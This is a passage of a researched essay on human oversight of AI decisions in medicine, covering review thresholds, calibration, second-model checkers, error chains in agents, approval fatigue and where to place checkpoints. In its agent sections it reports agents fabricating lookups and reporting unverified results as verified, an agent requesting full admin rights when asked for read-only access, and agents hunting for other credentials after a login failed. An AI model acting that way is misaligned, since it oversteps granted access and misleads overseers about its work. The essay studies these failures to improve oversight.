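The organisation gives each decision a score for how likely it is to be right, then sets a threshold. Software carries out the decisions that score above the threshold and sends the others to a person.

Suppose a renewal service handles 10,000 requests and its model gets 500 wrong. The 2,000 requests with the lowest scores contain 350 of those errors. If the service sends those requests to reviewers, 150 errors remain among the 8,000 automated cases, an error rate of 1.9%. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 350 errors will correct 210, leaving 290 overall, ignoring any correct decisions they wrongly overturn. If the service had instead picked 2,000 requests at random, the reviewers would have seen about 100 errors and corrected 60, leaving 440.

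Moving the threshold traces out a risk–coverage curve, which relates the share of cases automated to the error rate among them. Here is one possible curve for this service:

| Cases escalated | Errors among them | Error rate in automated cases | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 3.1% | 368 |
| 2,000 | 350 | 1.9% | 290 |
| 5,000 | 450 | 1.0% | 230 |
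| 10,000 | 500 | – | 200 |

The first 1,000 reviews correct 132 errors and the last 5,000 correct only 30.

Selective review looks even better once we count false overrides. If reviewers also overturn 1% of correct decisions, checking every case leaves 295 errors, while checking only the 2,000 doubtful cases leaves about 307 with a fifth of the work. If they overturn 3%, checking every case leaves 485 errors and selective review leaves about 340.

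The score should also reflect how much harm an error would do. Under NOHARM's severity weights, a case with a 2% chance of a severe error (0.48 points) should have priority for physician review over one with a 20% chance of a mild error (0.2 points).

### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right in about 90 of every 100 decisions it makes with 90% confidence, so an organisation can predict the error rate from the threshold.

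Without good calibration, the same confidence threshold can lead to very different error rates in different models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that give a probability for each answer option. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, JEV got 15 of 877 wrong (1.7%), while Solar Decide Flash got 96 of 752 wrong (12.8%). An organisation that tuned its threshold on JEV and then switched to Solar Decide Flash without changing it could have over seven times the error rate in its automated cases.

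A well-calibrated model can still be useless for choosing which cases to send to a person. If a model is right 95% of the time and attaches 95% confidence to every decision, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which decisions are wrong. Selective review requires the model to give wrong decisions lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

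In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), two openly available models were strongly overconfident, and adjusting a single temperature setting removed most of the miscalibration. But discarding the less confident answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model. The adjustment brings confidence closer to actual accuracy without adding any information about which answers are wrong.

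### Errors the model makes with confidence

The worked example assumed that 70% of the errors were among the least certain fifth of cases. Suppose instead that 300 of the 500 errors come from a guideline that changed last year, and the model applies the old advice with full confidence. The other 200 errors follow the original pattern, so the 2,000 escalated cases contain 140 of them. The 8,000 automated cases then contain 360 errors (4.5%), and 416 errors remain overall after review. Escalating 5,000 cases would still miss all 300 guideline errors. The service would notice nothing unusual, because it would still be escalating 2,000 cases and automating 8,000 confident ones.

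Rare diseases cause similar trouble. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was far too high on them, and that low accuracy limits what any confidence score can achieve. If a model diagnoses only 4% of rare cases correctly and a service automates the 10% in which the model is most confident, at most four in ten of the automated diagnoses can be right, even if the confidence scores rank the cases perfectly. For the eight small models in the study, this maximum ranged from 7% to 46%. The frontier models got 15.8% to 22.4% of rare cases right, so with perfect ranking all the diagnoses in that 10% could be correct, but these models were still wrong about most rare cases.

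A model can also be confident because the file lacks the deciding fact, such as a new pregnancy. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), models can ask for more information instead of deciding or escalating. This makes sense for renewals, since the patient can answer a question about pregnancy much faster than a physician can review the file. The study used synthetic cases, though. According to the paper, poor questions can prolong the process without improving the decision, and needless escalation can delay care.

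### Choosing a signal

The easiest signal to get comes from asking the model how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models tend to give high, round numbers and hedge less than people do. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer also depends on how one asks, and advises against routing cases on stated confidence alone. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on difficult medical questions with images and found that their stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

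A more expensive option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. When the answers are free text, software first groups those with the same meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes the usual measure, semantic entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers all mean "renew", *H* is 0. If five mean "renew" and five mean "stop", *H* is about 0.69, and the service should probably escalate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics* found that agreement between answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it better separated cases by how likely the model was to be right. Measuring agreement also cost about ten times as much to run.

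Agreement doesn't rule out confident errors, because ten identical wrong answers also give an *H* of 0. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 50 hard science questions. Agreement tracked correctness slightly better, but stated confidence gave the better risk–coverage curve. The differences were well within the margin of error, and neither signal was reliable by itself.

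Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to provide a statistical guarantee. Suppose an organisation has 99 such cases.

1. For each case, it computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high result means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. It sorts the 99 results from low to high and takes the 90th as its cutoff.
3. For a new case, it computes one minus the probability of each possible answer and keeps every answer that does not exceed the cutoff.

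The answers the method keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. The service can then automate a case when only one answer remains and send all other cases to a person.

This guarantee applies to all cases together, so the error rate among the automated ones can be higher. If the surviving answers include the right one in 95% of 10,000 cases, they miss it in 500. If all 500 were among 8,000 automated cases, the error rate there would be 6.3%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many answers survive. In the study of Arabic and English questions, it held in every setting, but the surviving answers were informative only when the model was accurate. With a weak model, most of the options may survive, and the service then has to escalate nearly everything. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites a test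 of image-reading models in which keeping false claims below 5% meant withholding more than 80% of all claims.

Another approach is to train a separate model to decide who should handle each case. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a model that learns to minimise the combined penalty for errors and experts' time. Unlike a confidence score, this accounts for whether the expert would do any better. Suppose a wrong renewal carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a review carries a penalty of 5. If the AI has a 2% chance of being wrong, automating has an expected penalty of 20. Escalating has an expected penalty of 15 if the physician would be wrong 1% of the time, so it is worthwhile, but 23 if she would be wrong 1.8% of the time, in which case the service should automate. The system in that paper can also withhold the AI's answer from the expert, which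 might reduce automation bias.

Learned deferral needs a lot of local evidence. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) notes that its method requires labelled data, which a new service may not have. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) says that a clinic would have to set its threshold before use and recheck it as its patients change. That study also counted a recommendation as right when it matched the treating physician's prescription, which may reflect which drugs were available or affordable rather than the best treatment.

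Fixed rules escalate cases regardless of the model's confidence, so they are the best protection against dangers that someone has foreseen. For example, a service could escalate every lisinopril request from a woman under 50 who has not answered a question about pregnancy. Rules do not protect against unforeseen dangers, and broad rules escalate many harmless cases. A high-stakes service should use rules for known dangers and a confidence score for the remaining cases.

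### Equal accuracy with unequal review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review different systems would need. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it.

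They calculated the reliability of the whole arrangement as:

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Here *c* is the share of cases automated, *a* is the accuracy on those cases and *h* is the share of escalated cases that a person resolves correctly. The researchers assumed that *h* was 90% and did not test any reviewers. The goal was a reliability of at least 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
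| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases escalated | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Implied error rate in automated cases | 22% | 16% |
| Lowest *h* that still meets the goal | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Accuracy and AUROC were nearly unrelated across the 16 systems, so a hospital can't use accuracy alone to estimate how much review a system will need.

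The estimates are well above 76% because Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin and required the lower end of a confidence interval to reach the goal. Across the goals they tried, the margin raised the share of chosen thresholds that passed on new cases from 46% to 95%.

The amount of review needed to meet a single reliability goal is a noisy way to compare models, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left few possible thresholds, and it met the goal only by escalating every case. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to which answers were correct. But Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%, because the nearest available threshold for Qwen gave much higher reliability than the goal required.

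For high-stakes decisions, it matters more that 16% of Sonnet 5's automated verdicts were wrong. With the goal raised to 85%, every system had to escalate more than 90% of cases. Selective review would therefore have saved very little work on this task at any standard a hospital would likely accept.

The assumption that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right may also be too generous. The figures for Sonnet 5 imply that a little under half of its escalated verdicts were right. A reviewer who caught 40% of the wrong verdicts and overrode 1% of the right ones would raise that share to about 67%, just short of the minimum for the 76% goal.

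### A screening trial with patient outcomes

The best evidence that selective review can work in practice comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, software that analyses X-ray images (not a language model) gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the others went to one, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

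In the AI group, about 90% of the scans went to one radiologist each, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers.

Finding more cancers does not by itself show that the arrangement is safe, since some may never have caused harm. The trial also counted interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, among about 106,000 women assigned at random. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of no more than 20%, so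 the new arrangement passed, although the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no difference in false alarms.

This trial is much stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because it follows real patients long enough for missed cancers to appear. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports using one reader instead of two, but not removing radiologists altogether. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

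*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea of the risk of having no person read the lower-scoring scans. The software version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If nobody had read the scans scoring 1 to 9, screening would have missed the other 12.9%.

### Insulin doses within a physician's limits

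UpDoc, an insulin-dosing phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, restricts what its software may do rather than sending uncertain cases to a person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2025, as Innolitics' *K253281* (2025) records. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the target blood glucose. Patients report their readings by voice, by text or through a connected monitor, and the software calculates their doses from the clinician's plan.

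A plan might start at 10 units a day, add 2 units whenever the average morning reading is above target, and stop at 40 units. A physician decides in advance how large each increase can be, but doesn't review individual increases before they take effect. DHInsights describes the advantage as steady progress, because patients don't have to wait months for an appointment to have their dose changed.

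The dose calculation is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. If the app's conversational part records a glucose reading of 120 as 210, the patient might get 2 extra units, but the dose limits would prevent an extra 200. A dose below the maximum could still be dangerous for someone who has stopped eating or whose kidneys are failing. The plan can include instructions for low blood glucose and related symptoms. In the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta notes that the system may withhold advice or direct patients to seek help.

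The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an older insulin system, which does not show that patients do better with it. In the FDA's summary, the entry for clinical studies is only "Not applicable". The company submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The clearance also lets the company make certain changes later, including to the largest dose a clinician can configure, so anyone relying on the limits should check whether they have changed.

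UpDoc's approach suits insulin because dose changes are small and frequent, and blood glucose soon shows whether they are working. A physician could set similar limits for blood-pressure tablets, but no dose of lisinopril is safe in pregnancy, so the physician would also need to set a rule about who may receive the drug.

### A second model as the reviewer

If physicians are too expensive to review every case, a model could do it instead. The simplest method is to have the same model check its own answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model, Qwen-7B, did this on a set of science questions. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, the error rate fell from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to mark it correct when checking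 its own answer.

A separate reviewing model with its own instructions and documents can do much better. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an assistant that answers questions about surgery. Physicians classified 357 of the assistant's responses as wrong. The reviewing model flagged 322 of those (90%) and 50 of the 928 correct ones (5%).

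Used as a filter, this judge would have sent 372 responses (29%) to a physician. The error rate in the remaining 913 would have been 3.8%, compared with 27.8% for all responses. This makes the judge a far better filter than stated confidence was in the audit study.

The judge caught many errors even though it and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One likely reason is that the judge had clinical documents that the assistant had not retrieved. The physicians also counted incomplete answers and unnecessary emergency referrals as wrong, and these are fairly easy to recognise with a checklist. The study does not report how dangerous the 35 missed errors were, and Collaco and colleagues warn that errors shared by the two systems could go unnoticed.

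Results were much weaker in a simulation where the documents were misleading. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six models write records, such as a summary of who had been told about a finding, for 48 synthetic cases. For 43 of the cases, the researchers also made a version with a plausible false statement, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung in a transfer letter. Before each write, fixed rules could block it, and a second model could then check any write that passed.

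| Safeguard | Attempts with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a checking model added | 13.2% |

Together, the safeguards removed about a third of these errors, though the effect of the rules alone could have been due to chance. Only 191 of the 595 blocks (32%) were justified. The unjustified blocks did little damage in the simulation because the models could revise their work, but in a hospital each one might take up a physician's time.

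A larger checking model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did no better when the researchers tried it with two of the six models. The models opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts, whether or not they then made an error, so missing the document was not the problem. Eminovic and colleagues think the remaining errors came from false statements that looked well supported, which a more capable checker can also accept.

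Shared errors like these limit how many errors any second model can catch. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 renewals, and a second model with the same 5% error rate decides each case again. The second model would repeat about 25 of the 500 errors if the two models' errors were independent, but 250 if it were wrong in half of the cases that the first model got wrong.

When a question has several wrong answers, two models can make different mistakes, and their disagreement would alert the service. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have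 given the same answer itself.

Using a second model from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as similar as those of judges from the same provider. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models also made nearly all the errors that a different kind of automated judge had made confidently.

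Giving the second model different information is probably more useful. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them the system had already received evidence against its error. A reviewer told to look for such evidence could have caught many of those errors. For a lisinopril renewal, the second model would search the full medical record for a pregnancy test rather than reread the text that led the first model to approve.

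## When one decision leads to the next

A language model can get almost every step of a task right and still often get the result wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all the steps in a 20-step task will be right 82% of the time, and in a 50-step task only 61%. Real tasks do better or worse than this, depending on whether later steps repair an early error or build on it. People overseeing these tasks often miss errors that set off no alarm, so which steps they check matters a great deal.

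### How errors add up

Renewing a prescription takes a short chain of steps, from reading the label to sending the order. An agent, meaning a model that chooses and carries out its own steps, may take dozens or hundreds. If all *N* steps must be right, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chain is right with probability *p*ᴺ. At 99% per step, a chain of 69 or more steps is more likely to fail than succeed.

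This assumes that every error is fatal. In practice an agent notices some of its errors, perhaps because a database returns an error message, and tries again. If it immediately repairs a share *d* of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 96% |
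| 50 | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 82% |

Errors may also cluster in difficult cases. Suppose the 1% error rate comes entirely from one case in ten, in which every step has a 10% chance of going wrong. Then about 91% of 20-step chains succeed instead of 82%, but only 12% of the difficult ones do. If the system could recognise those cases and escalate them, it would avoid nearly all the failures.

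Errors do more harm when an agent stores them, because later steps rely on them. Suppose an agent misreads a 10 mg label as 40 mg and writes 40 mg in its notes. It can carry out every later step correctly and still order the wrong dose, and the final file will be consistent throughout. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then put wrong earlier outputs into the models' history. The models' later accuracy fell.

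Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of repair with invented numbers. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step after that has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. With no repair, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% do.

### Where errors enter a long run

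The same paper, from November 2026, also traces where the errors in its 95 failed runs began. Most of the systems were answering research questions. In the typical run, the error occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the error around step 9 and the visible failure more than 30 steps later. Of the original errors, 42% were bad decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a lookup it never did.

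In 60 of the 68 runs where the system already had evidence against the error, the agents either never mentioned that evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some gym distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief.

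These numbers understate how well agents correct themselves, because they come only from failed runs, and a run in which an agent used the evidence and corrected itself would probably have succeeded. The annotator was also a language model, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well it agrees with human annotators using the same instructions. In 59% of runs, the starting point it marked was within one step of the "decisive" step that people had marked, though the two labels mean slightly different things.

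Because the errors occur early, there is still good reason not to rely on restarting a failed run. Going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error.

### Shorter tasks at higher reliability

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by timing skilled people, not the model. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

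In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the estimate fell to 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

A constant risk of failure per minute would predict a much smaller drop. If the chance of success halved with every 289 minutes of task length, it would be 80% at about 93 minutes and 99% at about 4 minutes. The measured drop was larger because the model failed at some short tasks and succeeded at some long ones. Keeping tasks short therefore protects less than a constant risk would imply.

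The 50% horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Earlier estimates were also imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. METR's tasks also come from software work, so nobody can convert these horizons into a safe number of steps for a medical agent, and prescriptions would need a success rate far above even 80%.

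### How organisations limit the chain

Many organisations keep the chains short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build agents, reports that 68% of 86 deployed agent systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. These figures are widely quoted, including by Wang and colleagues.

Every question was optional, so the percentages cover only some of the 86 systems. The 68% is about 41 of 60 answers, and the 74% is about 23 of 31. Respondents could name several evaluation methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge. The 86 systems include pilots as well as systems in full use, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. The survey closed in October 2025, so builders may now allow longer runs. The figures are decent evidence that short,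 supervised chains were common among these builders, but we can't infer much from them about how common such chains are across the economy.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 used a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting the agent plan freely. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. A fixed order makes each step easier to test. The final result is harder to test, because the team may learn of an error only when an insurer refuses to pay or a patient's treatment is delayed.

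### Confident reviewers and silent defects

A person at the end of the chain may not notice an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and failed a visible test in another third. In the rest, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

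Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a reviewer's assurance that she has checked the work is weak evidence that it is right.

Most of them did check something. The 43 failures break down as follows:

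| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example would not. Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who did not spent 5.8. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

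Feedback may help people resolve silent defects. Participants resolved 28% of them before seeing their results for the first three tasks and 51% afterward, although practice could explain some of the increase. The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

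The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and a good agent would give its reviewer far fewer reasons to stay alert. It may overstate the problem in another, because the participants had no stake in the code. One said they would have checked more if the tasks hadn't felt low-stakes.

### Approval fatigue

People who are asked to approve every step soon stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue, so this approach may not be safer than one check at the end. Approval fatigue overlaps with automation bias, but the number of requests causes it as much as trust in the machine does. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

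Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These are agreement rates, so they don't show how many dangerous requests users approved.

In a more informative test, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

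Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own files. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. An earlier version of the automated check also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

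Vague requests make approval even less useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script with an ordinary name doesn't show what the script contains.

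The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, cut requests by 84%. People also seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. Experienced users have made a similar change on their own. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when something looks wrong.

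### Where to put the checkpoint

If a person can review carefully only once, the best time is usually just before the first irreversible action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human review is not a meaningful control if it comes after the consequential change or relies on the wrong evidence. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a practical way to sort actions by reversibility and potential damage. Software blocks the forbidden actions, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person.

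Human approval does not prevent every irreversible error. If an agent sends an order and the confirmation gets lost, it may send the order again. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which leading models duplicated such actions in 56–74% of episodes. Attaching a unique number to each action, so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. This takes less work and is more reliable than asking a person to watch for duplicates.

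Changes to an agent's permissions also deserve a checkpoint, even when someone could reverse them, because they determine what the agent can do next. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project. They always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because they could otherwise change their own permission settings.

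Passing work to another agent can cause similar problems. In 10 of the 95 failed runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different one, so the team worked on the wrong question. The receiving agents had no reason to doubt their instructions. Software can compare the new instructions with the user's original request at every handover, which would expose the error at once.

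Checking at the end is best for work that nobody has acted on yet, such as a draft letter or code that is not yet in use. It is also what people mostly do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers set limits and agreed plans beforehand but did little monitoring while agents were running. In 2026 developers also reported agents acting outside their authorised scope, for instance by searching for other credentials after a login failed. Checking the final output can miss this kind of fault.

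The physician should check the lisinopril renewal just before the order goes to the pharmacy. She should see the photograph of the label and the dispensing record beside the agent's reading of them, because a summary by the agent would repeat any error it had stored. A much easier check can come earlier, when the software has just read the label and can ask the patient to confirm the drug and dose before any other step depends on them.

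## How much evidence would justify removing the reviewer

An organisation that wants to remove a reviewer needs evidence that patients would do about as well without her. For rare but severe errors, this takes thousands of carefully checked cases. For example, ruling out a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. The evidence also goes out of date as the model, the patients and the rules change, and once review stops, nobody sees most of the errors.

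### What to compare automation with

Full automation only has to give better results than whatever would happen otherwise. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a prescription renewal, and a health service could handle the requests in four ways. The numbers of patients severely harmed are invented.

| | Harmed by wrong decisions | Harmed by delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review within a day | 4 | 1 | 5 |
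| Rushed review after a week | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Full automation | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Appointment only, weeks away | 3 | 30 | 33 |

Automation makes the most harmful decisions here, but it still does less harm overall than the rushed review because nobody runs out of tablets while waiting for a decision. It looks excellent if the alternative is no timely service, but dangerous compared with careful review.

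An organisation should usually compare automation with the review patients actually get. However, it could make automation look good by understaffing that review first, so it should also ask what a better review would cost. If hiring two more physicians could turn a rushed review into a careful one, automation may not be the best option. The best option can also differ between patients, since some can see a doctor tomorrow and others have no doctor.

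A randomised trial can compare several arrangements directly. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Before seeing a specialist, patients used a chatbot alone, used it with staff help, or did not use it. The chatbot took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot alone, 3.17 with staff help and 4.41 without the chatbot.

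Tao and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can operate autonomously, which is reasonable for taking a patient's history. But a specialist still saw every patient in the trial, and the main outcomes were consultation time and ratings by patients and physicians. We therefore can't estimate from the trial how many patients would be harmed if the chatbot's diagnosis took effect without a specialist's review.

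### Better, or not much worse

A superiority test checks whether a new arrangement gives better results than the old one, while a non-inferiority test checks whether any shortfall is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* defines this margin as the largest acceptable difference.

Suppose a trial finds that automation severely harms 1 more patient per 10,000 than review does, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 fewer to 5 more. Automation fails the superiority test because the interval includes zero. If the non-inferiority margin was 6 more severe harms per 10,000, automation passes that test because the whole interval is below 6. Since automation's main attractions are speed and cost, non-inferiority is often the natural test.

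The confidence interval has to exclude any difference bigger than the margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small trial can miss a large difference. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues didn't show superiority, but the upper end of its interval was 8% higher odds of treatment failure, so it would have met a non-inferiority margin of 10% if the researchers had chosen one beforehand.

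Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, suggest that "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more accurate name, and ask who finds the inferiority acceptable. They advise a trial comparing drugs alone with drugs plus an implanted defibrillator in heart-attack survivors. About 4.75% of patients with a defibrillator die each year, and the margin would allow up to roughly 5.26% without one. That is about one extra death a year per 200 patients, in exchange for avoiding infections and other complications of the implant. Patients would disagree about whether this is acceptable.

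Researchers often give no good reason for their noninferiority margins. Willems and colleagues found only one trial protocol that justified its margin on clinical grounds, while the others copied earlier studies or gave no justification. Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023), in *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*, point out that margins should be acceptable to patients under international guidance, yet researchers, companies and regulators routinely choose them. *Through the looking glass* describes investigators who work out the largest trial they can afford and then justify a margin to fit it. A company that would save the reviewer's salary has a reason to prefer a wide margin. But a very narrow margin could keep patients waiting for a review that does them little good.

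The margin should be smaller than the benefit of review, and this limit doesn't depend on values. If review prevents severe harm to only 5 patients per 10,000, a margin of 6 per 10,000 would let automation pass even if it lost the whole benefit.

A trial needs many patients to rule out a small increase in harm. If 1 in 1,000 patients suffers severe harm with or without the reviewer, and the margin is one more per 1,000, the trial needs nearly 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is within the margin.

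### What a clean record can rule out

If a system makes severe errors at a rate *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

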